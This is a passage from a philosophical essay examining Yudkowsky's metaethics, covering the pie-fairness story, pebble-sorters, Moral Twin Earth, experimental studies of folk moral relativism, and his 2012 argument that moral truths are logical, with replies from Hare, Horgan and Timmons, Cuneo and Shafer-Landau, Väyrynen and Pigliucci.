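Yudkowsky supports the one-place reading with a story about five people who find a pie in the woods. One of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. Yudkowsky thinks a fair share is a fifth each, even if Dennis refuses to agree. If "fair" meant only "what everyone can be persuaded to call fair", there would be nothing in particular to persuade them of, and the same definition would work equally well for a nonsense word. Dennis might argue that he ought to choose the procedure for dividing the pie. Yudkowsky replies that it is also unfair for one person to choose the procedure,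 and that the same answer applies if Dennis claims the right to decide how the procedure is chosen, or makes the same claim at any higher level.

One reader reasonably objected that equal shares are right only if everybody is entitled to pie just by being there, and that there are other ways to divide a pie. Yudkowsky's argument shows that "fair" must mean something definite if people are to argue about it, but it does not show that the word means equal shares, or that Dennis means the same thing by it.

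### A prefix for everyone

Yudkowsky describes the pebble-sorters, imaginary creatures who care only about prime-numbered heaps, by putting a "p" in front of our moral words. A pebble-sorter p-should divide a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and music is p-pointless because it sorts no pebbles. He thinks humans and pebble-sorters can agree about all of this. They can also agree that humans are better than pebble-sorters, because humans care about sentient lives, and that pebble-sorters are p-better than humans. He chooses the human perspective, "not because it is the human one, but because it is right", and denies being a relativist at all.

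Several readers pointed out that a pebble-sorter could publish the same essay with the prefixes swapped. They argued that if the pebble-sorters' word gets a prefix, ours should too. Yudkowsky's reason for choosing the human perspective would then be that it is h-right, which sounds much less impressive. A defender answered that the prefix adds nothing, because "right" in English already refers to the thing we care about. Similarly, nobody says "h-Boston", even though humans named the city.

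That explains why English speakers can leave out the prefix, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint, which was about how the word gets its meaning. The philosopher Richard Chappell put the complaint more exactly in 2011. On his reading of Yudkowsky, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", which are things like happiness and freedom. It means this because the speaker, after suitable idealisation, wants X, Y and Z. The speaker's wants determine the word's meaning without being part of it, so a murderer's wants would give it a different meaning. Chappell thought, much as Lewis did about the rigidified definition, that the theory had moved the relativity to another place without getting rid of it.

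A critic of the view imagined a spaceship that had travelled for five years by clocks on Earth and one year by clocks on board. We could define "year" as a year on Earth, where most people live. The crew would then be wrong to say that one year had passed and would have to say "one s-year" instead, but nobody would think this refuted Einstein. A defender remarked that Yudkowsky is not a relativist about prime numbers even though humans ignore them, and that he is likewise not a relativist about morality even though a pebble-sorter might ignore it.

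The analogies differ in whether the two parties are talking about the same thing. The crew and the people on Earth are both measuring how long the voyage took, and neither clock is the correct one. But being prime and being right are different properties, so no one has to choose between them. Yudkowsky's defence therefore works if "right" and "p-right" are different properties, as rightness and primeness are, but not if they are more like two measurements of one voyage. Writing "right" without a prefix doesn't settle which of these is the case.

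### Which kinds of realism and relativism

Some of the argument was about what to call the view. Yudkowsky is a realist in the weak sense that he thinks some moral judgments are true, but a relativist can think so too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against confusing relativism with subjectivism. Subjectivism makes moral facts depend on minds, while relativism makes moral truth vary between people or groups. If the right act were whatever one particular ideal observer would approve of, rightness would depend on a mind without varying from speaker to speaker. Truths can also vary between people without being subjective. For example, "is six feet tall" is true of some people and not of others, but a person's height doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

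Readers also discussed what one of them called strong moral realism, the claim that all sufficiently intelligent and well-informed beings would agree about how the world ought to be. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He expects a perfect reasoner of any kind to agree that human morality isn't arbitrary, once it knows what we mean by "arbitrary", but he doesn't expect it to help.

| Claim | Does Yudkowsky accept it? |
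|---|---|
| Some moral judgments are true | Yes |
| An act would stay wrong if everyone came to approve of it | Yes |
| Every mind that knew the moral facts would act on them | No |
| The same act can be right for humans and wrong for Clippy | No |
| Speakers with different values may refer to different things by "right" | Yes |
| Some neutral standard ranks *M* above every other function | No |

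People who call Yudkowsky a relativist usually have the last two rows in mind, and people who call him a realist are thinking of the first two. In a later discussion, one critic complained that he had written his metaethics "in character (as a human)", when it ought to describe the situation from outside. Someone replied that there is no other way to write, because a theory that gave "morality" a new meaning would no longer be about morality. Both points seem fair. A theory of a word has to keep the word's ordinary sense, but it should also cover what happens when two speakers' ordinary senses differ.

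### Bob and Sally

Chappell had already raised the problem of disagreement in August 2008. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob's statement is true just when his own norms prohibit abortion, and they do, then Sally has no grounds to deny it. But they plainly disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky wasn't analysing morality.

Yudkowsky answered that Bob may be mistaken about what his norms imply. Bob's morality is more like a program than a list of verdicts, and even a short program can have an output that nobody could guess. Yudkowsky's example is a simple computer with a program of only twelve instructions. Before stopping, it would write so many 1s that their count has 1,440 digits. Bob's mistake could come from false beliefs about what a fetus can sense, or from deciding what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. He may also have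 stopped trusting his religious upbringing without noticing that it still affects how he weighs the arguments.

This explains how Bob can be wrong, but for Sally to contradict him, they must also be talking about the same thing. Yudkowsky thinks they should presume that they are. Each believes that most people, including the other, would come to agree with them after hearing the facts and arguments, and unless something shows otherwise, they can treat "Is abortion wrong?" as the same question for both of them. If they turn out to be asking different questions, they were both mistaken in thinking that they disagreed.

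The presumption can be reasonable even if the two functions are not identical. Suppose Bob's and Sally's fully worked-out moralities would lead to the same verdict on 99 of 100 disputed issues. On those 99, they can have a real argument with a right answer. They cannot tell in advance which issue is the exception, so it makes sense to argue about all 100. Jackson and Pettit say much the same of people whose moral theories overlap but never converge.

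Yudkowsky also proposed a test for whether people share a moral frame of reference. If a psychopath who knew all the facts would choose to take a pill that made him care about other people, then he and we still have something to argue about. Yudkowsky warned against deciding that another human fails this test just because we dislike his arguments.

In the 2011 discussion, Chappell changed the example to rule out these replies. Bob is against abortion, Jane is for it, and no information or argument would ever change either mind. Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that they are talking past each other. Chappell thought it was part of the concept of morality that two people who share the concept can still disagree in this way. He also objected that the theory makes people infallible about whether their deepest values are right. Bob may not know what those values are, but if they determine what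 his word "right" refers to, he can know without investigation that they are right. Most people think that even a person's most considered values could be bad.

Readers answered the second objection by arguing that people know their own values so poorly that in practice they are as fallible as the objection requires. That is true of Bob's opinions about particular acts. But the objection still applies to the general claim that Bob's values, whatever they turn out to be, are the right ones in Bob's sense of "right".

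Yudkowsky, like Jackson and Pettit, assumes that two people can disagree about whether a word applies to something only if they agree about what it takes for the word to apply. Jackson and Pettit's example is "poisonous". If one person calls a mushroom poisonous, meaning that it kills people, and another says it isn't, meaning that it doesn't taste bad, they have no dispute about the mushroom. The question is whether "right" works the same way.

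### The missionary and the cannibals

R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people with different values can still disagree about what is good. In his example, a missionary lands on an island of cannibals and learns from his grammar book that one of their words means "good". Like his own word "good", it is their most general word for praising people and things. But they apply it to bold people who collect more scalps than average, and he applies "good" to meek people who don't collect scalps.

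Hare thought it obvious that the missionary and the cannibals disagree. People use both words to commend, and the missionary and the cannibals commend opposite things. If each word only stood for the qualities its users look for, they wouldn't disagree, because he would be saying that gentle people are gentle and they would be saying that fierce people are fierce, and everyone could accept both statements. Hare took their disagreement as evidence against any theory that explains the meaning of "good" entirely by the features of good things.

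Expressivists can explain this disagreement without appealing to a common property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, if moral convictions are desires, two people can disagree by having desires that cannot both be satisfied and that lead them to act differently. Moral realists, by contrast, usually hold that a moral sentence has the same truth-condition whoever uses it, so they see a disagreement as a conflict between beliefs.

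### Moral Twin Earth

In papers of 1991 and 1992, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned Hare's example into an argument against a newer kind of naturalism. They borrowed the setting from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ. People there call it "water". Most philosophers agree with Putnam that the word refers to XYZ when they use it and to H₂O when we do. So a visitor from Earth who said "this isn't water" would not contradict a local who said that it was.

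Horgan and Timmons had in mind naturalists such as Richard Boyd, who thought that moral words get their reference in much the same way. On this theory, "good" refers to whatever natural property causes, in the right way, our use of the word. Horgan and Timmons therefore imagined a Moral Twin Earth. On Earth, the property that governs moral talk is described by a theory that judges acts by their results, while on Moral Twin Earth moral talk is governed by a different property, described by a theory of duties that hold whatever the results. People there differ a little from us in temperament, which explains why they settled on different principles, but they use their moral words as we do, to decide what to do and to criticise each other.

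Suppose someone could prevent two serious lies by telling one herself. An Earthling says this would be right, and a Twin Earthling says it would be wrong. The argument runs as follows.

1. If the naturalists' theory is correct, "right" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth.
2. In that case both speakers may be saying something true, and they no more disagree than two people who call different liquids "water".
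3. But they do seem to disagree. It would be natural for them to argue about the lie, and odd for them to stop once a linguist had explained that their words refer to different properties.
4. So the naturalists' theory is false.

In 2009 Horgan and Timmons used nearly the same example against moral functionalism, the view that moral words get their meaning from a network of shared moral beliefs. In this version, however long they argued, Earthlings' moral beliefs would mature into the theory about results, and Twin Earthlings' into the theory about duties. The two peoples' moral words would then have different meanings, and again the disagreement seems to vanish.

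The argument also applies to Yudkowsky's theory. Suppose the answer to the Earthlings' moral question, once they have worked through every argument, is that one should tell the lie, and the answer to the Twin Earthlings' question is that one must not. Their conversation would look exactly like Bob and Sally's. Both groups would assume they were asking the same question, and on Yudkowsky's account both would be wrong about that.

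### Three replies

Jackson and his allies can say that the example assumes too much. If Earthlings and Twin Earthlings could learn from each other, they might converge on one mature theory, and then their words would mean the same thing and their disagreement would be real. The example rules this out only if we stipulate that no argument would ever persuade either side. That stipulation is easy to forget when we imagine them arguing, because people who argue generally hope to persuade each other.

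In *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson also said that if convergence failed, we would have to speak of what is right for one moral community or another, where a community is a group of people whose beliefs would mature into the same theory. This is openly a form of relativism, and it refers to the community, which Yudkowsky leaves out. Jackson and Pettit can still reply that on any theory we have to find out whether two people mean the same thing by "right", but rival theories may imply different answers once the investigation is complete. On Hare's theory, but not on Jackson's, finding that the cannibals use their word to commend would provide most of the evidence needed to show that they disagree with the missionary.

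Janice Dowell's *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016) questions the evidence for the third step. A competent speaker's sense of what a word applies to is good evidence about her own language, because she has learned its conventions. Readers of the example haven't learned the language of Moral Twin Earth, so their feeling that its word means what ours does is poor evidence, too weak to refute a theory. Supporters of the argument can reply that the intuition is about the Twin Earthlings' thoughts rather than their word. We seem to disagree with what they think about lying, and we don't need to know their language to have that reaction. But the example describes their thoughts in our moral vocabulary. Saying that they think the lie "wrong" already translates their word as ours, and whether that translation is correct is the point at issue.

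David Plunkett and Tim Sundell accept that the speakers disagree but deny that their words must therefore mean the same thing. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), they discuss two people arguing about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. Both know everything relevant about the horse. One uses "athlete" in a way that covers animals and the other doesn't, so both may be speaking truly. They still disagree about how to use the word, which can matter if athletes get prizes and honours. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. People in these disputes seldom mention words, and may not realise that they are arguing about how to use one.

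The Earthling and the Twin Earthling could likewise be arguing about which concept to use. If they had to live under one set of laws, it would matter a great deal whose concept the word "right" expressed in those laws. Yudkowsky could then say that they disagree without giving up his account of what the words mean. But their argument would no longer be about the lie, although they would certainly say that it was. It is also unclear what they mean when they ask which concept they *should* use, since they use "should" differently too.

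### From Twin Earth to Clippy

Clippy is a much easier case for Yudkowsky than the Twin Earthlings are. The Twin Earthlings' word "right" has nearly the same role in their lives as our word has in ours. They use it to guide their actions, to praise and blame, and to settle quarrels. They feel guilty when they fail to live up to it, and they expect one another to give reasons. Clippy uses its word "clippyflurph" only to guide its actions. It has no one to blame and no quarrels to settle fairly. If we think the Twin Earthlings are talking about morality because their word shares the role of ours, we have much less reason to think that Clippy is.

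An expressivist who explains disagreement by conflicting desires will still say that the person and Clippy disagree, because they reach opposite decisions about what to do with ten tonnes of steel and only one of them can have its way. One of Yudkowsky's readers said much the same of a fox and a rabbit, since the fox is trying to eat the rabbit and the rabbit is trying to stay alive. Yudkowsky thought this stretched the word "disagree" too far. He said that natural selection doesn't disagree with us about what is good, and that we could not argue it into agreement. Two people bidding for the same painting also have conflicting desires, but they may have identical opinions about the painting. So conflicting desires are not sufficient for disagreement, even if the two often go together.

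Readers had a more practical worry about what would happen if humans and pebble-sorters went to war over the galaxy. Explaining to them that humans do what they should and pebble-sorters do what they p-should would not help. One reader thought the purpose of morality was to judge between groups with different interests, and that if it can't, the stronger side will win. Yudkowsky answered that game theory already deals with agents whose goals differ, without supposing that they disagree about anything. They can bargain, and two maximisers with different goals may both do better by compromising than by fighting, even if neither persuades the other of anything. A common moral vocabulary would not have stopped Clippy from fighting.

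Some cases fall between the Twin Earthlings and Clippy. One reader invented a species of winged aliens, otherwise very like us, who think it wrong for a mother to keep raising her son once he is ready to fly. They always arrange for someone else to take him, but they don't apply the rule to humans, whose children can't fly. The reader asked whether these aliens care about morality or about something that overlaps with it. On Yudkowsky's account, the answer depends on whether our own function, given the facts about winged children, would return the same verdict. If it would not, the aliens have a different function, though it may match ours on promises, theft and murder. It seems artificial to say that they stop talking about morality whenever they discuss who should raise a son who can fly. A theory that allowed degrees of talking about the same subject would describe them better. It would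 also allow a gradual change from real disagreement with the Twin Earthlings to mere conflict with Clippy.

### What people say about extraterrestrials

Much of this argument relies on what seems obvious to the people making it, and some philosophers report no firm intuition about whether they disagree with distant or imaginary peoples. Psychologists and philosophers have therefore asked other people for their intuitions. *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, reports six studies, one of which used an agent much like Clippy.

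Participants read about acts that almost everyone would condemn. In one, a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and in another, a man stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. Participants then imagined that a classmate thought the act wrong and someone else thought it permissible. The other person might come from their own culture, from an isolated tribe with the values of a warrior society, or from a race of extraterrestrials called Pentars, who have no interest in friendship, love or happiness and want above all to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Participants rated how far they agreed that, since the two judgments differed, at least one of them must be wrong.

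Participants tended to agree that at least one of two disagreeing judges must be wrong when both judges came from the participants' own culture. They agreed less when one judge came from an isolated tribe, and least when one was a Pentar, an imagined extraterrestrial. Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that ordinary people have no fixed commitment to objective moral truth and become more relativist as they consider points of view further from their own.

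These results fit both relativism and Yudkowsky's view of Pentars. He would say that neither the classmate nor the Pentar need be mistaken, because the Pentar's judgment is about something else. Asking participants who must be wrong therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The result for the tribe fits his view less well, since he thinks we should presume that other humans share our question, and the participants seem to have relaxed that presumption quite readily.

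In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018), Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe asked some people whether two speakers who made opposite moral claims disagreed, and others whether at least one of the claims had to be incorrect. The earlier question had combined the two. In some cases people were inclined to say that the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect. This matters for the Moral Twin Earth argument, whose second step assumes that two people who both speak truly cannot be disagreeing. If people ordinarily use "disagree" more loosely, they can be right that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree even if the two peoples' words refer to different properties. We would expect such answers on Plunkett and Sundell's theory, and also on Hare's.

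Lance Bush and David Moss later argued in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020) that most participants don't understand such questions as the researchers intend. Someone who denies that either judge "must be wrong" may only mean that she can't tell which one is, that people raised differently aren't to blame for their opinions, or that it is rude to call other cultures mistaken, none of which is a theory of moral truth. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright tried to avoid such confusions in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020) by explaining the options to participants more carefully, and still found that most favoured answers on which morality is not objective.

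The Pentar story has a further problem that better instructions would not fix. Participants are told, in English, that a Pentar thinks the stabbing is "permissible". If that translation is correct, the Pentar has made a claim about permissibility, and on Yudkowsky's view the claim is false. If the Pentar actually thinks that the stabbing makes no difference to the number of pentagons, the claim is probably true, but "permissible" is the wrong word for it. Participants have to guess which of these the Pentar thinks before they can say whether anyone is mistaken.

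## The argument of 2012 that moral truths are logical, not physical

Whether a Pentar has said anything about permissibility depends on what "permissible" refers to. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that "right" refers to a fixed question, but he said little about what sort of thing that question is. He returned to this in late 2012, in a series of introductory essays on LessWrong. Two essays about numbers and apples lead up to *By Which It May Be Judged*, which argues that moral truths are logical.

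### Explaining numbers to someone who has never heard of them

*Logical Pinpointing* asks what "2 + 2 = 4" is about. Numbers take up no space and nothing happens to them, so nobody can point at one. Most of the essay is a dialogue in which someone tries to explain numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. The logician believes everything the speaker says but keeps thinking of other structures that fit the description, so the speaker has to keep adding rules.

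| Rule | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| 0 is a number, and every number has a successor | A list that comes to an end |
| 0 is not the successor of any number | A circle in which 1 follows 0 and 0 follows 1 |
| Two numbers with the same successor are the same number | A line that loops back, so that 1 follows both 0 and 2 |
| 0 is the only number that is not a successor | A second line with its own starting point |
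| Whatever is true of 0, and passes from each number to its successor, is true of every number | Extra circles, and extra lines with no beginning or end |

The last rule is the principle of induction. If Sx is the successor of x, it says that for every property P,

if P(0), and if P(x) always implies P(Sx), then P(x) for every number x.

Suppose there were an extra line of objects besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let P be the property of lying on the line that starts at 0. Then P is true of 0 and passes from each number to its successor, but it isn't true of everything, which the rule forbids. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two collections that obey all five rules match exactly, 0 with 0 and successor with successor.

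The proof depends on the words "every property". A second-order language can express claims about all properties, while a first-order language can generalise only about objects. First-order arithmetic therefore replaces the principle of induction with an endless list of rules, one for each property that its own vocabulary can define. "Lying on the line that starts at 0" is not one of those properties, so some unwanted structures still satisfy the rules. Suppose we add to the rules a new name, c, and the claims that c is not 0, not 1, not 2, and so on. Any finite number of these claims are true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. By a basic theorem of first-order logic, if every finite part of a list of claims can be true, the whole list can be true. So some structure satisfies all the first-order rules and also contains an object beyond every ordinary number.

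Many statements are true in all the surviving structures. *Second-Order Logic*, a later essay in the series, points out that they all contain infinitely many primes, for example. But other statements are true in some of the structures and false in others, and the first-order rules leave those statements undecided.

In *Accounting for Numbers*, the economist Steven Landsburg objected that second-order logic gets its extra power by assuming too much. He argued that nobody can work out the consequences of a second-order rule from its form alone, because we first have to know what "every property" covers, which amounts to knowing which sets of numbers there are. Yudkowsky has therefore explained numbers only by taking sets for granted. This is a serious problem for explaining mathematics from scratch, but a smaller one for a theory of morality, because making moral truths as secure as facts about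 sets would already be a good result.

Yudkowsky concludes that mathematicians use axioms to make clear that they are talking about numbers, not to ask people to take claims on trust. Once that is clear, every question about numbers already has an answer, even if nobody has asked it.

However, picking out a structure in this way is easy. The logician says that unicorns could have axioms too, and that people who disputed whether a unicorn must be attracted to virgins would be talking about different models. Rules for ranking futures by their paperclips would also describe a definite structure. So if morality is a logical entity, moral claims can be true, but being a logical entity gives morality no advantage over Clippy's ranking.

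### Two heaps of apples

In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky considers the claim that the product of the numbers of apples in two heaps, one of two and one of three, is 6. He argues that the claim refers to the apples through cause and effect, because they cause us to see them, and to the number 6 through the axioms of arithmetic. It can't be a purely mathematical truth, because someone could make it false by eating an apple, and it can't be purely physical, because there is no 6 on the table.

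We find out whether the sentence is true by counting the apples in each heap and multiplying. This is what Yudkowsky means by running a logical function over the physical world. The sentence still limits what can be on the table, because it is true only if the heaps contain 1 and 6 apples, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 6 and 1.

Whether a function applies can depend on physical facts. Apples in a bowl stay separate, so two apples and two more make four. When two clouds collide, they may form one bigger cloud, and no choice of axioms will make them behave like whole numbers.

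Yudkowsky uses the same method on a harder sentence, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have." Nothing in the world corresponds directly to this, because Oswald did shoot Kennedy. But we can start from the actual physical causes of the shooting, remove Oswald's part, and work out logically what follows. If no second gunman was waiting, nobody shoots Kennedy.

From such examples Yudkowsky draws what he calls the Great Reductionist Thesis, that everything meaningful can eventually be expressed as a combination of physical and logical reference. The thesis implies that a theory is unfinished if it needs a third ingredient, such as experiences or free choices that can't be explained further. An early reader asked, "Why two?" Yudkowsky replied that it might eventually be one, and that the proposals for a third kind of thing lacked the crispness of the other two. That is a good reason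 to look for reductions, but it doesn't show that they exist. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky was writing as if he had shown that the list was complete, when experiences might still belong on it. The complaint matters because the argument about morality uses the thesis as a premise.

### Dividing a pie among three

*By Which It May Be Judged* begins with fairness, using a smaller version of the pie story. Zaire, Yancy and Xannon come across a pie at the same moment, in territory nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks fairness means giving equal weight to everyone's ideas about what is fair.

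Since none of them baked the pie or has any other special claim to it, Yudkowsky thinks that fairness here comes down to a simple function:

*F*(one pie, *n* finders) = 1/*n* of the pie for each finder.

The scene in the woods is the physical input, and with three finders the output is a third for each of them. This verdict is true in the same way as the sentence about the apples.

Xannon's proposal sounds open-minded, but it is circular, like defining "fair" as whatever people can be persuaded to call fair. A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose Xannon's rule is to average the three people's ideas, and that Zaire sincerely believes it would be fair for Zaire to have everything. Then the three ideas about Zaire's share are 1, 1/3 and *x*, where *x* is whatever Xannon's rule produces. So

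*x* = (1 + 1/3 + *x*) / 3, which gives *x* = 2/3.

The rule gives an answer, though a strange one, only because Zaire and Yancy have ideas about fairness that don't refer to anyone else's. If all three held Xannon's view, the equation would be *x* = (*x* + *x* + *x*) / 3, and every possible division of the pie would satisfy it.

Most real disputes about fairness also involve work, need and promises, so it can be hard to tell whether people have a wrong picture of the world, are misapplying the function, or are using the word "fair" for different functions. Someone who thinks there are two pies, or that Zaire has no feelings, has a wrong picture of the world. If there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive, someone who still insists on equal shares, so that all of them starve, may be misapplying a principle of equity that implies drawing lots.

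### From the *Euthyphro* to logic

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Atheists often challenge believers with a version of this question, asking whether it would be good to kill babies if God commanded it. Yudkowsky extends the question from God's commands to everything physical. His argument, with its unstated premises filled in, runs as follows.

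1. No change in what a god commands would make it good to kill babies.
2. Rewriting a stone tablet of morality, or rearranging any other physical thing, would not make it good either.
3. What no physical change can alter is not a physical fact.
4. So it is not a physical fact that killing babies is bad.
5. Every fact is physical, logical or a mixture of the two.
6. So it is a logical fact that killing babies is bad.

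The essay goes from the second step to the last in a sentence or two. It supports this move by saying we can tell that a truth is logical when we can't concretely picture a coherent world in which it is false.

The second step needs a qualification, because physical changes often alter what is right. Väyrynen (2021), in *Against Moral Contingentism*, gives the example of kicking dogs for fun, which wouldn't be wrong if dogs had shells like armadillos and didn't mind. The morality of killing would also change if the victims came back to life a moment later. So Yudkowsky has to mean that nothing could make killing the babies good if the babies, their deaths and the consequences stayed the same. The function stays fixed, and the babies are part of its input.

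Some readers answered the first step on behalf of believers by suggesting that God's will may be the same in every possible world, so that no possible god commands the killing of babies. One of them compared the dilemma to asking whether a road sign is a triangle because it has three sides or has three sides because it is a triangle. Another reader replied that if God's desires never vary, we can describe their structure without mentioning God, just as we can talk about multiplication without mentioning apples. But a believer who agrees with Aquinas that God is by essence goodness itself will say that this description leaves out part of its subject. The believer can therefore accept that goodness never varies and still deny that it is a matter of logic. Philosophers with no interest in defending God have also found ways to hold this view.

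### Water, and a third kind of fact

In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths are known only by experience. "Water is H₂O" is the usual example. Chemists had to discover it, yet there is no possible world in which water is anything else. So a truth can hold in every possible world without being a truth of logic.

The example also casts doubt on the third step. It is surely a physical fact that water is H₂O, yet no physical change could make water anything else. A naturalist can say the same of goodness. If "good" refers rigidly to some natural property, such as producing happiness, then rewriting a tablet would not change what goodness is, just as it would not change what water is.

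Yudkowsky could reply that chemists discovered only what is in our rivers, and that the necessity comes from how we use the word "water". Many philosophers would accept this. But a naturalist can likewise say that the necessity of moral truths comes from how we use "good", and still think that goodness is a natural property. "Produces the most happiness" is also a function that takes in a physical situation and gives a verdict. Yudkowsky and a naturalist could therefore agree about the function and all its verdicts, and differ only over whether to call the resulting facts physical.

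Non-naturalists can accept every step before the fifth and reject that one, saying that moral facts are neither physical nor logical. Yudkowsky's only argument against this is the Great Reductionist Thesis, which he says people will eventually establish with a lot of work. Supervenience gives a better reason to resist non-naturalism. McPherson concludes in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience* that non-naturalists have few attractive ways to explain why moral facts never differ unless other facts do. A function explains this easily, because the same inputs always give the same output. So Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing if it claims only that logic explains the fixity of morality better than non-natural facts would.

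### The moral fixed points

One form of non-naturalism comes surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's view. In *The moral fixed points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) list ten claims of the kind they think any moral system for beings like us must include. Among them are that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, that it is wrong to break a promise someone is relying on merely because keeping it is inconvenient, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. By "wrong" they mean wrong unless something else outweighs it.

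Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think these claims are conceptual truths. They regard a concept as an abstract way of thinking that different people can share, not as an idea in someone's head. They call the claim that x is F a conceptual truth if it is part of the essence of the concept F that anything falling under the concept x must also fall under F. On their view, the concept of wrongness by its nature covers slaughtering people for recreation, so no further fact about the world is needed to make it true that such slaughter is wrong.

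They offer four signs that a claim is of this kind. It is necessarily true if it is true, it helps to fix the boundaries of its subject, people who have the concepts find its denial bewildering, and they can know it just by understanding it. The claim that two sets with the same members are the same set has all four signs, and they argue that the fixed points do too.

They restrict the fixed points to beings like us in worlds like ours, because they aren't sure that slaughter would be wrong among people who regenerated shortly after being killed. We would expect this restriction if moral truths come from a function with physical inputs. But unlike Yudkowsky, they think it very unlikely that moral concepts reduce to natural ones, and they count the fixed points as non-natural truths. So even if basic moral truths hold because of what moral concepts are, it doesn't follow that physics and logic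 are all there is.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view also implies that someone who denies every fixed point has a conceptual deficiency, though this may only be a failure to acknowledge what a concept plainly implies. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, argue that error theorists have no such deficiency. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, doubts that any substantive moral claim is a conceptual truth. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau had anticipated that doubt and pointed out that conceptual truths can be substantive and far from obvious. For example, a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge, but this wasn't at all obvious before 1963. The example shows that a person can understand a concept well and still miss one of its implications, but it doesn't show that the wrongness of humiliating people is such an implication.

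### Worlds with different moral laws

Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen doubt that basic moral principles hold in every possible world. Schwarz, in *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, quotes Fine's conclusion that necessity has three distinct sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order. For instance, the natural order explains why nothing can travel faster than light, although other possible worlds may have different laws of nature. *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* compares moral laws to laws of nature in this respect.

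According to *What is normative necessity*, a truth is normatively necessary if it would have been true whatever the non-normative facts were. If Yudkowsky is right about the tablet, basic moral principles meet this condition, since no rearrangement of atoms would make them false. But on the paper's view, there may be a world just like ours, atom for atom, in which different moral principles are true. If so, basic moral principles are not logical truths, because logical truths hold in every possible world.

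This view can also use the structure of the apple example. *Scanlon's modal metaphysics* (Rosen, 2020) describes T. M. Scanlon's theory that contingent non-normative facts and pure normative principles together explain what reasons a person has. The theory has two parts, as Yudkowsky's account does, but the normative principles need not be logical.

Hattiangadi (2018) argues in *Moral supervenience* that some moral truth, such as that suffering is bad in itself, could be false in a world physically identical to ours, because we can conceive of such a world. Yudkowsky's argument relies on our being unable to imagine one. Neither appeal to imagination is very strong evidence. Someone who has never tried to factor 1,957 can seem to conceive both that it is prime and that it isn't, though one of these is impossible.

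Väyrynen has a better argument against Fine and Rosen. He imagines a man called Wayne who is exactly like him, in a world that differs from ours only in its moral laws. Pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five people is wrong here but right in Wayne's world. Väyrynen asks why one rule should have authority over him and the opposite rule over Wayne. The trolley, the people and the consequences are the same, and the usual arguments for and against pushing make no reference to which world it happens in. On Fine and Rosen's view, moral requirements would be arbitrary.

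This is a good reason to think that basic moral principles are the same in every possible world. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Supervenience and the autonomy of essence*, note that much recent work assumes that moral facts cannot vary on their own. But non-naturalists can accept this too, so it supports only the claim that moral principles are necessary, not that they are logical.

### Why the question would still feel open

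In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that Moore's question sounds open because nobody can write out the moral function. In 2012 he added that even if someone did, people would still wonder whether the act it ranks highest is really right, because they can't read their own source code, meaning the processes by which their brains produce the sense that an act is right. When someone judges it right to rescue a child, her feeling is about the child's life and happiness, not about functions. Her brain wouldn't recognise the same thing written as a formula, so she could agree that the formula ranks the rescue first and still wonder whether the rescue is right.

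The essay first discusses the feeling of elegance that Yudkowsky gets from an unexpectedly short proof. The feeling can be correct or mistaken, since elegance has to do with things like brevity and generality. If someone rewired his brain to produce the feeling whenever a proof contained a lot of vowels, those proofs wouldn't become elegant. He adds that the feeling itself would become "vowelly". Several readers doubted this. One described Bob, who is disgusted by rotten fruit and by men kissing, and whose therapy removes only the second reaction. The reader saw no reason to think that disgust would then feel different to Bob. That seems plausible, but the answer to Moore doesn't depend on it, because vowels would have nothing to do with elegance however the feeling changed.

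Yudkowsky's explanation would work equally well if the formula were wrong, because a person reading a false formula for rightness would also fail to recognise it and wonder whether it was correct. Her doubt is therefore no evidence against the formula, but she can't rely on recognising a correct one either. She would have to apply it to many cases and compare the results with her own judgments.

Yudkowsky also explains why he doesn't call his view rigid designation. He says that someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the word "numbers" has attached the sound to something else, without saying anything false. He cares about fairness, not the word "fair". He also thinks the world consists only of physics and logic, so he has no place for designation unless someone can reduce it to those two.

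Neither reason counts against what philosophers mean by the term. They agree that people could have used any sound to mean anything. A causal account of how people came to use a word would be the kind of reduction he wants, and he needs some such account himself.

### Pigliucci, and the axioms nobody has written

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied on the blog Rationally Speaking, accepting much of Yudkowsky's argument but taking morality's axioms from human nature. In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, Pigliucci (2013) agrees about the pie, and that no change to the physical universe would make it right to slaughter babies. He objects when Yudkowsky says that the function behind "better", once we work it out, will rank life and consciousness above paperclips. Pigliucci thinks that biology justifies this assumption, but that logic and physics don't. In a footnote he rejects the reply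 that biology is really physics, since nobody could produce a workable quantum theory of social life.

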